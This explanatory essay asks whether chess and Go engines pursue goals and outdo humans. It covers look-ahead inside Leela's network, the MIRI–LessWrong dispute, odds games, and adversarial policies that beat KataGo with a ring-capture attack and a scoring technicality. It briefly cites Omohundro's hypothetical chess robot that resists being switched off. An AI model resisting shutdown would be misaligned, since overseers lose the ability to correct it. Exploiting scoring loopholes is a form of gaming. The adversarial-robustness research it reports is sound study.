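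### Looking ahead inside the network

Another approach is to look inside the engine for signs of planning. An engine's tree search looks ahead because programmers wrote it to do so. It is less clear whether the network also looks ahead. It might be closer to a tablebase, with many habits, such as attacking two pieces at once, that happen to produce good moves.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero's policy network with search switched off. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on the third move, counting both players' moves. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had already represented the rook's move when it chose the knight's.

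The researchers made a small change to the position that altered which first move was best, ran the network on both versions, and copied its internal activity for one square from the altered version into the original. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, the original activity for that square must have held information used to choose the move. The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Copying its activity in one of the later layers had an average effect large enough to reduce the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect less than a third as large.

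Jenner and colleagues then found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In some puzzles, setting just one of the about 1.5 million numbers there to zero had an even clearer effect. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, it lowered the probability the network gave the right move from 50% to 18% or less. A simple classifier could also identify the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

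These results come from 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, positions where looking ahead is especially likely to help. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the signal for the seventh was weak. The network also considered more than one line. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered to one winning sequence, the network often switched to the alternative. But the effects varied greatly with the type of position, so the network does not seem to search the same way in every position.

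The network doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move, but the final output was a different move. The winning move was usually a sacrifice or another forcing move, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet one. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

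Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe play, which works well in ordinary games but leads to mistakes in these unusual positions. They also checked whether the training targets favored the safe moves, by running the search that produces those targets. That search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. The network's own value estimate was also higher for the position after the winning move in 97% of cases.

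*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar failure in a later Leela network. White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. The paper traces the low probability to features that gave too much weight to defending against threats around one of White's pawns. This is a detailed study of a single position, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

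These findings count against the view that the network is just a large collection of habits, but they make it harder to say that the network alone pursues winning. Training seems to have given it a preference for safe moves because they usually help it win, but that preference sometimes makes it miss a win. The complete engine comes closer to pursuing victory, because given enough time its search finds the winning moves that the network misses. Look-ahead does not reveal which goal a system has, because an engine trying to lose would need it just as much.

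### The dispute over whether engines have goals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene, treats the chess engine Stockfish as a clear case of a machine with a goal. MIRI's *The Problem* defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome. This does not require human-like desires or emotions. Stockfish qualifies because no opponent can make it go easy on them, and because it changes its plans at once when something gets in the way.

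MIRI also makes the stronger claim that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Plans keep going wrong in a large and surprising world, so a system that completes a long task must be able to get around obstacles and be disposed to keep returning to its objective.

The tablebase can win long endings without planning, but only because every position could be listed in advance. That is impossible in the kind of world MIRI has in mind, so the tablebase is a weak counterexample to the claim. Stockfish gives the claim only modest support because chess is also much simpler than that world. The engine has all the rules and the full board position, and the only uncertainty is which legal move its opponent will choose.

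*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the example altogether. It points out that an engine doesn't make illegal moves or object to its opponent's. The engine also doesn't try to frustrate human opponents, set traps for weaker ones, or look for more games to win. An agent really trying to win would do at least some of these things.

Two of the post's other arguments are weaker. One is that an engine receives no reward for winning after training. That is true, but AlphaZero's search still scores every finished game it reaches, and people often pursue goals without any reward along the way. The other is that an engine does not know that the boards it receives come from the same game. AlphaZero's network takes in the eight most recent positions, along with counts of moves and repetitions, so it has at least some information about the game's history.

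The post's main argument still holds after these corrections. Many different goals would lead to the same moves on a chessboard, but only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in the wider world. Training rewards nothing that happens off the board, so there is no reason to expect it to produce one of those few goals. Steve Omohundro imagined a chess robot that resists being switched off because it could then win no more games. That robot has a goal of the wider kind, which nothing in Stockfish's training would give Stockfish.

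A MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* replied in the comments and accepted much of this. They said they had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that a chess engine would become dangerous with enough optimisation. The example was meant to answer people who think AI will never outdo humans at intellectual tasks or pursue a goal over many steps. In the staff member's view, engines do have goals, and they are safe because they have so few possible outputs. One could list every chess move in advance and check that none would kill anybody, but one could not do this for the outputs of a general system.

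The poster answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model can produce almost any text, but the poster expected that training one to play chess would not make it want to win. Both explanations can be true, since an engine with few outputs could do little harm whatever it was aiming at, and its narrow training gives no reason to expect it to aim at anything beyond the board.

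The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raises a more general objection in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He argues that a computer follows simple instructions and has no wants or desires. The results can be too complex for anyone to understand, but in his view complexity is not evidence of agency, and if an AI system behaves as though it has a goal, that is a property of its training.

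Fortnow is writing about AI in general, but his argument would apply to Stockfish too. Several of his readers objected that it proves too much. One noted that brains may also work by computation, and people still seem to have desires. Another suggested that a system that follows instructions at one level can count as an agent at a higher one, much as Dennett's chess computer does. Fortnow could reply that human desires do not come from somebody else's training procedure, but it is not obvious why a goal's origin should decide whether it is real. He does not deny that machines can show goal-oriented behaviour, and MIRI does not say that they must have desires like ours.

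Much of the disagreement disappears once each side's definition is clear:

| What it takes to have a goal | Endgame tablebase | Stockfish or AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the goal predicts what the system does (Dennett) | Yes | Yes |
| The system keeps steering towards an outcome despite obstacles (MIRI) | Yes, in the endings it covers | Yes, on the board |
| The system chooses moves by working out where they lead | No | Yes |
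| "Trying to win" also describes what the system does off the board (*Chess bots do not have goals*) | No | No |
| The system has wants of its own, apart from its training (Fortnow) | No | No |

People who accept different rows of this table can agree about everything Stockfish will do and still disagree about whether a system with much broader training would carry its goals into new situations. Game engines provide little evidence on that question, because their situation never changes in the relevant way.

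The third definition suits the argument from game engines best because it separates an engine from a tablebase and doesn't require the engine to have feelings or ambitions. By this definition, AlphaZero is an agent with a fixed goal, which is to use legal moves to reach a position that the rules score as a win, whatever the margin. The goal covers only the current game and doesn't include getting to play another.

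## In what sense the engines are smarter, and by how much

The usual measure of an engine's lead over people is the difference in Elo rating. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and Magnus Carlsen a peak of 2882, the human record. For this gap of 818 points, the rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(818/400)), or about one point in 112 games. The post adds that Carlsen would almost certainly score that point as two draws, or one draw in every 56 games, with hardly any wins.

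For ordinary players, the formula gives a chance of winning too small to test. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports a rating of roughly 1100, which implies one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish 14, rated 3549. Titotal adds that the true chance is probably even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

These figures are extrapolations, because human and engine ratings come from separate pools of players, with Carlsen rated against other people and Stockfish against other engines. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change the forecasts for games between engines, so only games between engines and people can be used to align the two scales. Few such games take place on equal terms. Marcogio9 (2024) remarks in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that for more than 20 years they have been too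 one-sided to interest anyone.

Ratings differ a great deal even between pools of human players. In March 2026 a version of Leela Chess Zero that starts with a handicap played more than 400 fast games against titled players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) rates that performance at 2582 on the blitz scale of the international chess federation (FIDE), 2614 on FIDE's scale for slow games, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. Mistaking the Chess.com rating for a FIDE blitz rating would introduce an error of 454 points, enough to predict a 93–7 score in an even match.

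The best engines are far ahead of Carlsen, but 800 rating points is only a rough estimate of the gap. Odds games measure it more directly, because people can increase the handicap until the match is close.

### An amateur against Stockfish without its queen

In 2023, titotal played Stockfish 14 on Lichess at its highest level, where it searched 22 moves deep and took one second a move. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering a queen.

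The winning plan was to avoid gross errors and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Chess players count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. By this count, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18 and the lead grows to 50%. Exchanges also leave the engine with fewer pieces for setting traps.

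Smaller handicaps were much harder to exploit. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won or drew almost all of them. Titotal lost about 20 in a row before drawing one, and needed another 30 to get a win. A rook is usually counted as worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal points out that a rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so for most of the opening Stockfish was playing as though it had all its pieces. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

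The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat something much better than a grandmaster.

A serious objection to drawing that conclusion from Stockfish is that its search assumes the opponent will find the best reply. A player who is a queen down has no good moves against an opponent like that. Suppose Stockfish is a queen down and has two moves. One sets a trap with a single correct answer, after which Stockfish is lost at once. If the opponent misses it, Stockfish wins the queen back. The other move holds out longer but sets no problems. Stockfish will choose the second move, because it assumes the trap will fail.

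Suppose the opponent is an amateur who finds the right reply 30% of the time. If Stockfish averages 0.02 points after the right reply and 0.90 after a wrong one, the trap is worth 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.90, or about 0.64 points. The quiet move might be worth 0.10. If Stockfish chose its move as though the amateur played as well as it does, it would play the quiet move and give up most of the points it could expect from the trap.

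titotal suspects that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish against an amateur when starting without a rook, by choosing traps that amateurs tend to miss. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who had given up his queen, though this was partly because a child has less idea of how to use an extra queen. An extra piece has no fixed value in rating points. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

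### Engines trained on human mistakes

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero went on to build engines for odds games, in which the engine starts without some of its pieces. Their ordinary networks played these games poorly. A setting called contempt makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker, but Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the quality of play still fell quickly as the number of missing pieces grew. The problem was worst when the bishops were missing. The network played as if they were still there and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created.

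So the volunteers trained the network further on games played at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human players, mistakes included. According to Marcogio9, the retrained network then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, in an unofficial match with at least 15 minutes a side. The best earlier result at that speed was by Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, which had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 over three matches with grandmasters.

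Jeremy Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025) collects the games that Lichess users had played against one of these bots and sorts the results by handicap, speed and the human's rating. The bot offers 14 handicaps, from playing without both knights to playing without its queen and both rooks. In Gillen's own games, Leela overcame the disadvantage more often than not. He compares playing it to playing chess while tired, because he kept blundering and no single win against it felt difficult.

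Gillen thinks the data overstate Leela's strength, perhaps by a couple of hundred rating points. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or move on to a harder setting, while people who keep losing often carry on. Leela also moves fast, and its opponents tend to copy its pace and play worse than they would against a person. A commenter added that people may resign early, since the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. One user played more than a thousand games at the largest handicap, enough to distort the results for the user's rating band.

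Organised matches avoid some of these problems, because the players are known and have a reason to try. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman, who now runs the odds bots from his home computers, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers an event at slow, classical speed and Leela's blitz record against leading grandmasters. The table adds Lenderman's match and the winner of the March 2026 challenge, counting draws as half a point.

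| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 44½–14½ |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem rated 1900 to 2463, 2025 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
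| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura, 2025 | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn |

Xiong won a $300 prize that Kaufman had offered to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. The closest of the others, an international master, scored 25 points to Leela's 32. Leela's losses lasted more than 70 moves on average, which used up much of its opponents' time.

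Most of these games were very fast. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that such games prove little because it is too easy to overlook something simple. Kaufman accepted in the same forum thread that the bots would perform several hundred points worse at long time limits. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was about 600 points lower in Jerusalem (2321) than in blitz (2909).

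Still, the Jerusalem result is impressive. The players could win prize money and could think for an hour and a half or more, while Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, on a single home computer. Lichess measures a player's accuracy by comparing each move with Stockfish's choices. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% or more.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from these games that, at classical speed, a player rated about 2600 would have an even match against Leela at knight odds. If a knight is worth about 1,000 points to such a player, as Kaufman's older estimate suggests, Leela with all its pieces would be rated about 3600 on the human scale. That is close to Stockfish's rating of 3700, which comes from games against other engines. The agreement is encouraging but rough, because it relies on adding two of Kaufman's estimates,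 and the older one may be partly based on engine ratings.

### Handicap stones in Go

In a Go handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. The best professionals need about two against KataGo. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against it with a two-stone handicap. KataGo's main developer had earlier given two stones as the figure for the very best players at tournament speed, and thought three or four might be right for weaker professionals or very fast games.

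KataGo has had a little training for handicap games. In some of its self-play games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides are given this information. The stronger side learns to steer for positions in which a shallower search goes wrong. But both sides run the same network, so neither learns which mistakes are typical of people. KataGo's developer is fairly confident that professionals and top amateurs are better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker opponents, although KataGo would beat them all in an even game. An engine trained on human errors, as Leela was, could probably give professionals more than two stones.

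### Whether winning by other people's mistakes counts

Leela's odds games show that playing close to perfectly is a different skill from beating the actual opponent, though the two normally go together. In ordinary games Stockfish does both better than anyone. When it starts without a queen, it may still play closer to perfectly than Leela's odds bots, because they take risks that a perfect opponent would punish. But the bots are much better at beating people at those odds.

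A commenter on Gillen's post said, with some uncertainty, that until recently an odds bot did worse against people if it ran more than about 1,000 simulations for a move. By this account, the extra search found the refutations of its best tricks, so the bot stopped playing them, even though its opponents would often have missed those refutations.

If "smarter" means more skilled at reaching a given goal, then an engine should be judged by whether it beats its actual opponent. By that standard, titotal's nine wins showed more about Stockfish's assumptions than about how much skill can make up for a missing queen. Kaufman reports that a player generally needs to be around international master level to break even in blitz against Leela when it starts without its queen.

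Even so, titotal was right that skill has limits. Xiong beat Leela with an extra queen for a knight, and a larger handicap lets almost anyone win. A commenter on Gillen's post who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life beat Leela on about the tenth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. They did this by exchanging pieces until they could examine every remaining threat.

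An engine can deserve credit for intelligence even when it wins only because its opponent blunders. Graham Laight, another contributor to the thread about the queen-for-knight challenge, pointed out that odds engines are designed to cause human blunders and cannot win or even draw without one. But this hardly distinguishes them from other chess players. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, nobody has ever won from the normal starting position without a mistake by the loser. An engine playing with a handicap needs larger mistakes and has to create the conditions for them. In Jerusalem, Leela kept positions complicated enough that even master-level players eventually overlooked something.

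This kind of superiority is hard for the losing player to see. Someone who loses to a brilliant sacrifice can admire it afterwards, but Gillen's account of his games is mostly about his own blunders. A person could lose hundreds of such games without noticing how Leela caused those blunders.

### Blocked positions

The engines' weaknesses have appeared when people changed the starting position, but Stockfish can also misjudge positions that follow the normal rules and would give a beginner no trouble.

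*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes a drawn position that Stockfish scores as winning for White. White has extra pieces, including rooks, but a wall of blocked pawns keeps them away from Black's king. White can offer a rook to try to open the wall, but Black can decline it and move the king back and forth forever. Anyone who sees that the wall cannot open can tell that the game is a draw.

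The error comes from how the engine combines search and evaluation. In chess, a player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. When that point lies beyond the end of Stockfish's search, every line it examines stops at a position in which White still has the extra pieces. The evaluation rates these positions highly, so the search gives the current position a high score too. The score falls only when play has gone on long enough for the search to reach the draw.

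A person gets the answer by reasoning that the pawns cannot move, no piece can get past them, and nothing White does will change either fact. This argument covers any number of moves at once. Looking further ahead eventually gives Stockfish the answer, but not the argument.

Such positions also arise naturally. The post's author recalls spending a long time on a puzzle with a friend and concluding that a line ten moves deep ended in a blocked draw. Stockfish had marked their answer wrong, but when they played through its preferred line, its score gradually changed to a draw. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero does no better on these positions.

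A commenter gave a practical reason why the developers have not made blocked positions a priority. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of test games against the previous version, and blocked positions are so rare that code to detect them has not improved results enough to justify its complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to build a version that handled these positions but was slightly weaker overall. The author suspected a deeper fault, that Stockfish evaluates a position piece by piece, while a person takes in the whole. Both may be right, because the tests measure only game results, not how well Stockfish understands a position.

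Stockfish seldom loses a game because of this fault. When it has the extra rooks in a blocked position, it draws, as a perfect player would. It loses half a point only if it plays into such a position when it could have won another way. KataGo, by contrast, has lost games because of its worst known weakness.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a strategy that beats KataGo, whether or not it worked against other opponents. They trained an adversary by a method close to AlphaZero's, with two changes. First, the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. Second, its tree search used KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random play and faced early, weak versions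 of KataGo, then the strongest version, which was given more and more search.

The researchers' first adversary won by a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules that KataGo used give a player no credit for territory that still contains enemy stones, even if human players would agree that those stones are dead. The adversary left such stones on the board, and KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9% of its games on points. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such situations, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

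They repeated the attack against the corrected KataGo and found a strategy that does not depend on how the rules count points. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. A human player would see the danger and save the group in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

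The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which the researchers judge KataGo to be well beyond the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

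Yet the adversary is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's page *Human games*. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they place all players on a single scale. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so the formula would rate the adversary far above the best engine in the world, and Wang higher still.

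People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. On a public Go server he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it nine extra stones. Wang and colleagues note that a professional with that handicap would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

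Other Go engines also have this weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong engine, without having trained against either. Human players have since used the ring strategy to beat both engines and other leading Go programs. Wang and colleagues also describe a separate project in which Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a private copy of AlphaZero running 800 simulations a move.

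### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win unless KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move.

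Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two of their own. First, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary in turn. Second, they built a Go engine around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. They did this to test a suggestion from KataGo's developer that the original network judges whether a group is safe by combining information from nearby points, and that this method fails on large rings.

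In each case they trained new adversaries against the finished defence. The 27% in the second row comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | Simulations a move by the defender | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on more such positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
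| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same defence, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries won with versions of the ring attack. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people find every version about equally easy to defend against. Another adversary used a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot legally recapture. This adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations.

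Each defence made KataGo hard to beat with attacks it had already met, and nine rounds of training could make even a fresh attack almost useless once KataGo searched enough (the 4% in the table). Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one attack, and they think training against a large enough collection might eventually work. But they also found that each new version of the ring could work against KataGo again. A beginner who has understood one ring, by contrast, does not need a separate lesson for a ring of another size.

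The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. The researchers mainly suspect self-play. An engine that only plays an opponent with the same blind spot will seldom see it exploited, so training does little to remove it.

No one appears to have run a comparable test of these defences since, so it is unclear how well the KataGo networks of 2026 would withstand such attacks. KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to the ring attack, so switching to transformers is unlikely to have solved the problem by itself. Shin seems to have won his two games by ordinary play, so they don't show whether the attacks still work.

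### Whether an engine with such gaps is still smarter

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that an engine can be far better than people at chess without being better in every position. Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions and still beats everyone. KataGo is a less comfortable example. Professionals and amateurs used it for about three years without exploiting the ring weakness, and researchers found it only by training a second program against an unchanging copy of KataGo. Nobody can do this to a human champion, but if someone could play millions of games against an unchanging copy of one, they might well find a silly-looking strategy that the champion always fell for.

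Another forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, takes the opposite view. Strong human players have beaten the strongest engines, and the aim in Go is to beat whoever is on the other side of the board. On this view, the comparison with a frozen champion is less favorable to KataGo than it seems. A champion who lost a large ring of stones would look out for rings in the next game, but KataGo's network does not change between games, so Pelrine could win repeatedly with the same idea. Most people consider the ability to learn from defeat part of being smart.

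The two sides agree on the facts but differ over which opponents should count. KataGo is much better than any human on average against the opponents a Go player normally meets. But it is weaker than many amateurs if judged by its worst results, because an amateur who knows about the ring would not lose to that tactic in 14 games out of 15. Tseng and colleagues also judge engines by their worst results, asking whether an engine can avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, and KataGo fails that test.

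For the argument from game engines, average performance is the more natural measure, since people also call a human champion the best player based on results against ordinary opponents. By that measure, the premise that an engine is smarter than any human at pursuing its goal holds for Stockfish, and for KataGo if one adds "in normal play". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, so other games may not need this qualification.

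But these failures show that a player can be smarter than people without seeing everything a good human player sees. KataGo finds moves that no professional would find, yet it misses the ring, a threat that a novice can learn to see in a few minutes.

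## Knowing that it will win without knowing how

The programmers who write Stockfish cannot beat it. Before such programs existed, many people doubted that a machine could outplay its maker, because its maker would have written every rule it followed. But Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) allows that a chess machine might well defeat its designer, and adds that an annoyed designer could easily weaken its play.

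W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who built early self-adjusting machines, argued in his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" that it could. A designer could give the machine a source of random variation and have it keep the variations that worked. The machine could then learn good play that its designer had never thought of, much as natural selection produces animals that nobody designed.

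### Samuel's checkers program

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of play. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features. Samuel supplied a list of features that might matter, and the program adjusted the weights as it played against a copy of itself. In one series of tests, many of the features started with the wrong sign, so the program counted advantages as drawbacks or the reverse. It detected this after 13 or 14 games and corrected the signs without Samuel's help.

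Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he reported that people who had played the checkers program told him it showed originality, both in its tactics and in how it weighted its strategy. Wiener conceded that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it only after it had finished its task, too late for their criticism to change anything.

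Samuel replied in *Science* four months later, defending almost exactly the belief that Wiener had rejected. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of the reply. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. By 1964 the program was beating him consistently, but he told Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, that it used no technique that people couldn't use. He said it won by memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears were largely unjustified.

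Samuel let his checkers program learn the signs of most features, but he set its goal himself by fixing the sign of one, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. If he had reversed that sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have become better at it with practice.

Wiener was right about the moves. Samuel's rules determined them only in the sense that axioms determine a theorem, which mathematicians still have to find. A player at the board can't use an analysis that would take a few years. Samuel also told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of intelligence than the machine's own. AlphaZero makes this hard to accept for chess, because its designers supplied the rules and a training method and did not need to play well themselves.

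### What a belief in a better player predicts

Samuel knew what his program was trying to do but could not foresee how it would do it. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of mind, in which people are surer of the result than of the moves. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, the novelist who could not write his superhuman character. According to Arbital, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up foreseeing its moves to build something that played better than they could, but they still knew it would try to win.

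The belief that a player will win has content even if the believer can't predict the player's moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any given position, he would predict that either player would make whatever move looked best to him, so his forecasts for the two would be identical. But he expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov, and he could be wrong.

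The claim that nobody can predict a smarter player needs some limits. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result, but anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue could have predicted its moves by running the copy. The claim therefore has to be about people predicting unaided in the time available. It also has to be about a player's moves taken together, because many single moves are easy to guess. If Deep Blue's queen is under attack and only one move saves it, a beginner may well guess that move.

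Chess statisticians can allow for this using a model described in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*. It gives each move a probability based on the player's Elo rating and how good the move is compared with the alternatives. Under this model, agreeing with a computer means much more when many moves are nearly equal than when one is clearly best. The model works for human players because engines can evaluate their moves. It would work less well for the strongest engine, because there is no better engine to evaluate its moves.

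### A player that draws its moves at random

Arbital shows what the belief adds by imagining a second player, RandomBlue. On each turn, someone writes down the probability of each move Deep Blue might play, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. That person's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but nobody would expect the two to get the same results.

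Suppose a grandmaster is playing against Deep Blue, which is choosing between three moves. The grandmaster thinks there is a 70% chance that it will recapture, a 26% chance that it will castle and a 4% chance that it will offer a rook. Recapturing or castling would give Deep Blue an expected score of 0.70 points. The rook offer looks like a blunder, and the grandmaster thinks there is only a 4% chance that it works. If it works, Deep Blue wins. If it doesn't, Deep Blue's expected score is only 0.05 points. Assume for now that Deep Blue always sees whether the offer works and plays it only if it does. To isolate the effect of one move, assume also that the random draw decides only this move and that Deep Blue plays the rest of the game either way.

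| | Deep Blue chooses the move | The move is a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the rook offer | 4% | 4% |
| Expected score before the move | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Expected score after a quiet move | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the rook offer works, once played | 100% | 4% |
| Expected score after the rook offer | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The rook offer is equally surprising in both columns. If Deep Blue plays it, the grandmaster should conclude that it works, because Deep Blue would otherwise have played something else, so the surprise is bad news for the grandmaster. If the move is drawn at random, the grandmaster learns nothing about whether it works and should still think it is probably a blunder. Its expected score is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.05, or about 0.09, which makes the surprise good news.

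The first row of scores shows only a small difference because the random draw affects just one move. The real RandomBlue draws every move at random. If each position offered a similar unsound sacrifice, RandomBlue would play 40 moves without choosing one in only about one game in five. Ashby's machine also produced moves at random, but it kept the ones that led to wins, whereas RandomBlue plays whatever move it draws.

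RandomBlue gets stronger as the forecasts improve. A person who knows nothing about chess can give 20 legal moves a 5% chance each and be perfectly calibrated, but RandomBlue would play like someone who knows only the rules if it used that forecast. With a flawless forecast, it would play the same moves as Deep Blue. How much weaker RandomBlue is than Deep Blue therefore shows how much of Deep Blue's skill the forecaster lacks.

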